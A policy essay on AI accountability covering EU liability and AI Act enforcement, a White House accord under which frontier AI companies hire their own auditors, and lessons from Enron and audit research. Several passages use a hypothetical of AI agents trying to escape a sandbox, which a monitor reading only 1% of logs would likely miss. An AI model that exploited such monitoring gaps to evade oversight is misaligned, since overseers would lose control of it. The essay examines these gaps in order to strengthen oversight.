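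The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service would be much weaker in Europe. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

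The directive could therefore turn a developer's test results into evidence for a victim. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, not discrimination or purely financial losses. A family like the Raines, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, could use it if similar harm happened in Europe with a newer product, but the refused borrower could not.

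The borrower would have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law. In a racial discrimination case, for example, the bank would have to disprove discrimination once the applicant had established facts that suggested it. Those facts would be hard to get because the bank holds the figures for the district. A consumer organisation could gather complaints from many applicants and, once the high-risk rules apply, bring a collective action over a breach of the act.

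### How record-keeping changes an organisation

All these procedures depend on records. The bank's system must log its operation automatically, the bank must keep the logs for at least six months, and its staff must document how they tested and supervised the system. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how such record-keeping affects the organisations that do it.

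Philip Agre argued in 1993 that people usually have to reorganise an activity before computers can track it. Someone divides the work into units that a computer can record, and staff then adapt to what it records. Chappidi and colleagues built on this idea, using the term "accountability capture" for when an organisation reshapes its work so that it can give an account of it. They give the example of employers that logged when staff swiped their cards at the office door. Some employees swiped in and soon left, so Amazon began requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant recording departures too.

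To see whether anything similar happened with records about algorithms, the researchers recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, an online survey platform. They selected 100 who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems. These 100 people came from 21 countries and answered multiple-choice and open questions about their organisations' records.

Of the 100 respondents, 87 said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and one described people altering records in bulk to meet their targets and changing them back after the audit. Forty-seven said their organisation used the records to monitor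 or improve staff performance. Only 11 had received questions or challenges about their records from outside the organisation.

The survey is small, and most participants had five years' experience or less. They described their own workplaces, and the researchers could not check their accounts. Only 31 said their organisation kept records to comply with the law, so the study is better evidence of how organisations use records in general than of what the AI Act will do. Still, the problem could easily arise at the bank. Suppose managers count how often each loan officer overrules the system and ask about every case. Officers may start accepting bad scores to avoid questions. The logs would still show a human reviewing every decision, and an inspector who read only the logs would think the oversight was working.

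### Too much burden or too little enforcement

Industry's main complaint is that the act adds to rules that already overlap. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a 2025 policy brief, describes the EU's digital laws as entangled and partly contradictory. The bank in the example would have to follow data protection, consumer credit and banking rules as well as the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Their best argument was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so companies risked paying to comply twice. This was a good reason to delay the high-risk rules, though the delay leaves applicants without the new protections for another 16 months.

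The argument is much weaker for the most powerful general-purpose models, because only a few companies build them and most are rich. In March 2026, an official said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Critics of the Act's enforcement point to the AI Office's limited resources. Christoph writes that the unit for models with systemic risk is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

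Four months is too short to expect a fine, especially since in October the Commission was still drafting its procedure for imposing one. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would have five years to act under that draft, and that six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The long limit protects a slow investigation from running out of time but doesn't speed it up. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a fine over the Hugging Face attack would come in the autumn of 2028.

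## The White House accord: outside auditors hired by the companies they check

The European Commission can order an AI developer to hand over documents and can fine it for a misleading answer. The US federal government has no comparable power over frontier models and instead asked the leading companies to arrange their own oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general; Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*.) Each company agreed to have an outside auditor check its safety controls, but nobody is responsible for checking the auditors.

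### What the companies signed

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its working text, under which each company should have four layers of control:

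- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
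- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but did not define the phrase. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which would normally pursue a company that misled consumers with a false promise.

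The commitments could still gain some legal force by accident. California is already suing OpenAI partly over its public assurances about sandboxes and oversight. If a company falsely announces that it complies with the accord, a state attorney general could try the same argument.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, announce a timetable for its technical controls and hire an external auditor, which has no deadline for finishing its work. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

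Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before their own standards are due. The auditor's job also seems to have changed. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". But under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, which it could do without testing a model.

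### What the text leaves open

Under the accord, a company should "partner with" its auditor. Presumably the company chooses, pays and can replace the auditor, since the text gives no one else a role in doing so.

The accord's text does not cover what the auditor may see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's outside investigators had to agree not to examine its safeguards, and an auditor under the accord could accept similar limits. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, citing internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before that attack. An auditor who could read such emails would learn much more than one who saw only written procedures.

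The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the text does not mention publishing it or sending it to the government. In Bovens's terms, the company is the actor and a few of its own directors are the forum. Independent directors can be demanding, but their power depends on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

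If the auditor finds a fault, the committee should make sure the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline for the fix and does not require the company to delay a release in the meantime. The White House has not announced a penalty for missing the December and January dates.

Even a competent and honest auditor could miss a serious danger under these terms. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 AI agents a day and has staff read a random 1% of the activity logs within 24 hours. The auditor checks six months of records and finds that staff read every selected log on time. The control is operating as intended, so the developer passes. But if five agents try to break out of their sandbox one afternoon, the chance that staff will read any of their logs is about 5%. The accord lets the developer decide what share of the logs staff should read.

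### What the auditors want

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who hope to carry out the assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but says nobody has defined who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which she calls a critical gap. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her examples include a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, and another that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system.

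She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, defined criteria, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of audit quality. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so such rules would probably bring it business and keep out cheaper rivals. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

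The argument is sound despite the interest behind it. A developer that needs only to have hired an auditor has little reason to pay more for a thorough one. If a careful firm quotes $3 million for four months' work and a careless one quotes $300,000 for two weeks, hiring either meets the White House's deadline. Some accountants had made a similar point before the accord existed. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, supported a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act but warned that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happened.

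### The case for a voluntary scheme

On the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that the models are so complex that an outsider would find it very hard to get into them. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves some questions unanswered.

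The best argument for the scheme is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have outside auditors three months after signing. Congress is at an impasse, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A voluntary scheme could also show which kinds of audit work before legislators write audits into law, though that will be difficult if only the companies' boards see the results.

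Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Enron and its auditor

American accountants regulated themselves until 2002. Public companies had to have their accounts audited, and the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work. This ended after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

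Enron had kept debts and losses off its books, partly through partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In November 2001 Enron admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit services. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and one noted afterwards that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its work for the company.

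Enron's fees were a tiny part of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have survived losing the client. But the partners who ran the Enron account had far more to lose than the firm did. Partners at a large firm that audits an AI developer could be in the same position, even if the developer provides a small share of the firm's income.

The reviews by other firms gave no warning. Deloitte examined Andersen's audit practice in 2001 and passed it, and Andersen announced the result a month after Enron's bankruptcy. By then, Andersen's staff had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by that time almost nothing was left of the firm.

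### The rules of 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, still has companies pay their auditors but sets new rules for the relationship. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee. The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge must hand over the account after five years, and the act makes it illegal for executives to mislead the auditor.

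The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards and registers every firm that audits a company listed in the United States. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's members and can overrule it.

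A 1995 law requires an auditor who discovers a serious illegal act to tell the company's board if managers do not deal with it. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must inform the SEC.

These rules answer most of the questions that the White House accord leaves open:

| Question | Auditor of a listed company | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|
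| Who chooses and pays? | The company, through independent directors | The company |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever it needs for its opinion; misleading it is illegal | Not stated |
| Who gets the result? | The public gets the auditor's opinion | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad finding? | Investors see it, and the SEC must hear of serious illegality that managers ignore | The committee ensures that the company fixes it |
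| Who checks the auditor? | A public board that can fine or bar it | Nobody |

The accord's committee of independent directors resembles one of these reforms. The others exist because Congress did not think independent directors were enough.

### Whether oversight improved audits

Audits since 2002 are hard to compare with earlier ones because the act changed so much at once and Enron had frightened accountants. Phillip Lamoreaux found a better comparison in a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need a registered auditor, but some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared the auditors that inspectors could visit with those they could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.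 Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors are tougher on clients when someone may check their work.

The inspectors still often find that an auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. This was true of 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick risky audits on purpose, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Some auditors have also tried to cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over this and over its staff's cheating on training exams.

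The most direct evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

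Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment cannot show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But many auditors worked under both systems, so the old results were probably not due to incompetence.

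### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Financial auditors have rules for what counts as revenue, but AI auditors have no agreed rule for how often a model may try to deceive its developer, or for how many hours of testing are enough to conclude that it can't help make a weapon. Some standards are emerging. Desai mentions a new service that combines an established review of a company's security controls with a certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. But the six companies have only just agreed to write minimum standards for their own controls. Inspectors would need some standard for good auditing before they could find fault with an AI auditor's work.

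Accounts for a finished year also stay the same while the auditor reads them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6, so an auditor who spent four months on the earlier model would have reported on an outdated product. Auditing the company's general procedures avoids this problem, but it examines the model less directly, and the model is what could cause harm.

Financial audits also have attentive readers, because investors lose money when accounts are false, and they can sue. The people a frontier model might injure are mostly strangers to its developer and will never see the audit.

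The AI audit market is also much smaller. Andersen had about 2,300 listed companies as clients and still gave way to one of them. A specialist that audits only the accord's signatories has at most six clients, and a dispute with one could cost it a sixth or more of its income, so AI auditors may need more protection from their clients than accountants do.

### Audits as reassurance

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that audits can become "rituals of verification". Audits had spread through Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power thought the public knew surprisingly little about whether audits worked, and that their main effect was often to reassure people.

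He described how this happens. An auditor can't watch everything a hospital does, so it examines the hospital's system for checking itself. The hospital learns to produce the documents that the auditor looks for. If it keeps them separate from its real work, the audit changes nothing. It may instead reshape the work to suit the documents, as in the "accountability capture" that Chappidi and colleagues studied. When a scandal breaks despite a clean audit, people usually blame the particular auditor and demand more audits, but seldom ask whether auditing could have found the problem.

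The accord fits this description closely. Its external auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, and a committee then reads the auditor's report. In the example of the 10,000 agents, people at every layer could do their jobs conscientiously while nobody read the logs that mattered. Zuckerberg's aim of building public confidence would be good if that confidence depended on the auditors' findings, but a company can announce on 31 December that it has hired an auditor, before the auditor has found anything.

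Power's argument is hard to test, since almost any audit can look like a ritual to someone who expects one. The Gujarat experiment counts against its most pessimistic reading. The old audits there were close to pure ritual, but when the rules changed on how auditors were paid and how their work was checked, the auditors reported more honestly and the air got somewhat cleaner. The Gujarat auditors had the advantage of measuring the smoke itself rather than only inspecting the factory's procedures for measuring it.

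### Accredited outsiders

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho compared audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), and proposed a different arrangement. They focused mainly on auditors who have no contract with the company, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. The accord does nothing for these auditors, because the auditor it provides for is the company's contractor.

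Outside auditors struggle to get access to companies' systems and risk retaliation when they do. In August 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Raji and colleagues propose giving qualified outsiders a protected right of access. An oversight board, partly modelled on the one for accountants, would accredit them and set standards for their work. A national system for reporting incidents would help auditors decide where to look. Companies would still have duties after the audit.

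Suppose several hospitals report that the triage software from the earlier example overlooks patients with jaw pain. Under a plan like this, a university team could apply to the board for access. The board would check the team's competence and financial ties, and the vendor would have to provide the model and could not sue the team under its terms of service. If the team found the fault, the vendor would have to respond to the finding. The team could be blunt because it would not need the vendor's permission or money for its next audit.

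The plan needs a law, and a board with enough money and expertise to judge the auditors. Frontier developers would also object that each outsider with deep access is another person who could leak a dangerous model or a trade secret. The objection is fair, and for the most capable models the board could probably admit only a few outsiders, under strict security. A university team can't work inside six companies year-round, so hired auditors would still have to do the routine work.

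### Levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, focuses on that routine work. In January 2026 Brundage and a large group of co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI aims to establish what a good audit involves and does not plan to carry out audits itself.

The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by a third party, with secure access to confidential information, of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and its practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor looks at the whole organisation, including models that the company uses only internally, and not just at a product on the day of its release. To let readers compare audits, Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels":

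- At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust.
- At level 2, they get more access, look at the organisation more broadly and verify more for themselves.
- At level 3, they rely still less on the company's word.
- At level 4, they verify continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

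Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general now, and level 2 for the most advanced ones soon. The higher levels need methods that nobody has developed yet.

In the example of the 10,000 agents, a level 1 auditor might accept the developer's statement that reading 1% of the logs is enough. A level 2 auditor could ask why the developer chose 1%, talk to the staff who read the logs and search a sample of the unread ones. Under the accord, both could sign the same kind of report. If each company had to state the level of its audit, the board and the public would at least know how much the auditor had checked.

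The proposal is weaker on what would force a company to buy a demanding audit. Brundage has suggested that insurers, investors and large customers could insist on one. This may work for risks that would cost those groups money, but less well for harm to other people. The proposal also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest. AVERI faces this problem too, because its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives.

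The companies could adopt part of the Gujarat system without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign an auditor to each of them, and have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. An auditor could then write an unfavorable report without risking its next contract, though the company would still not have to act on it.
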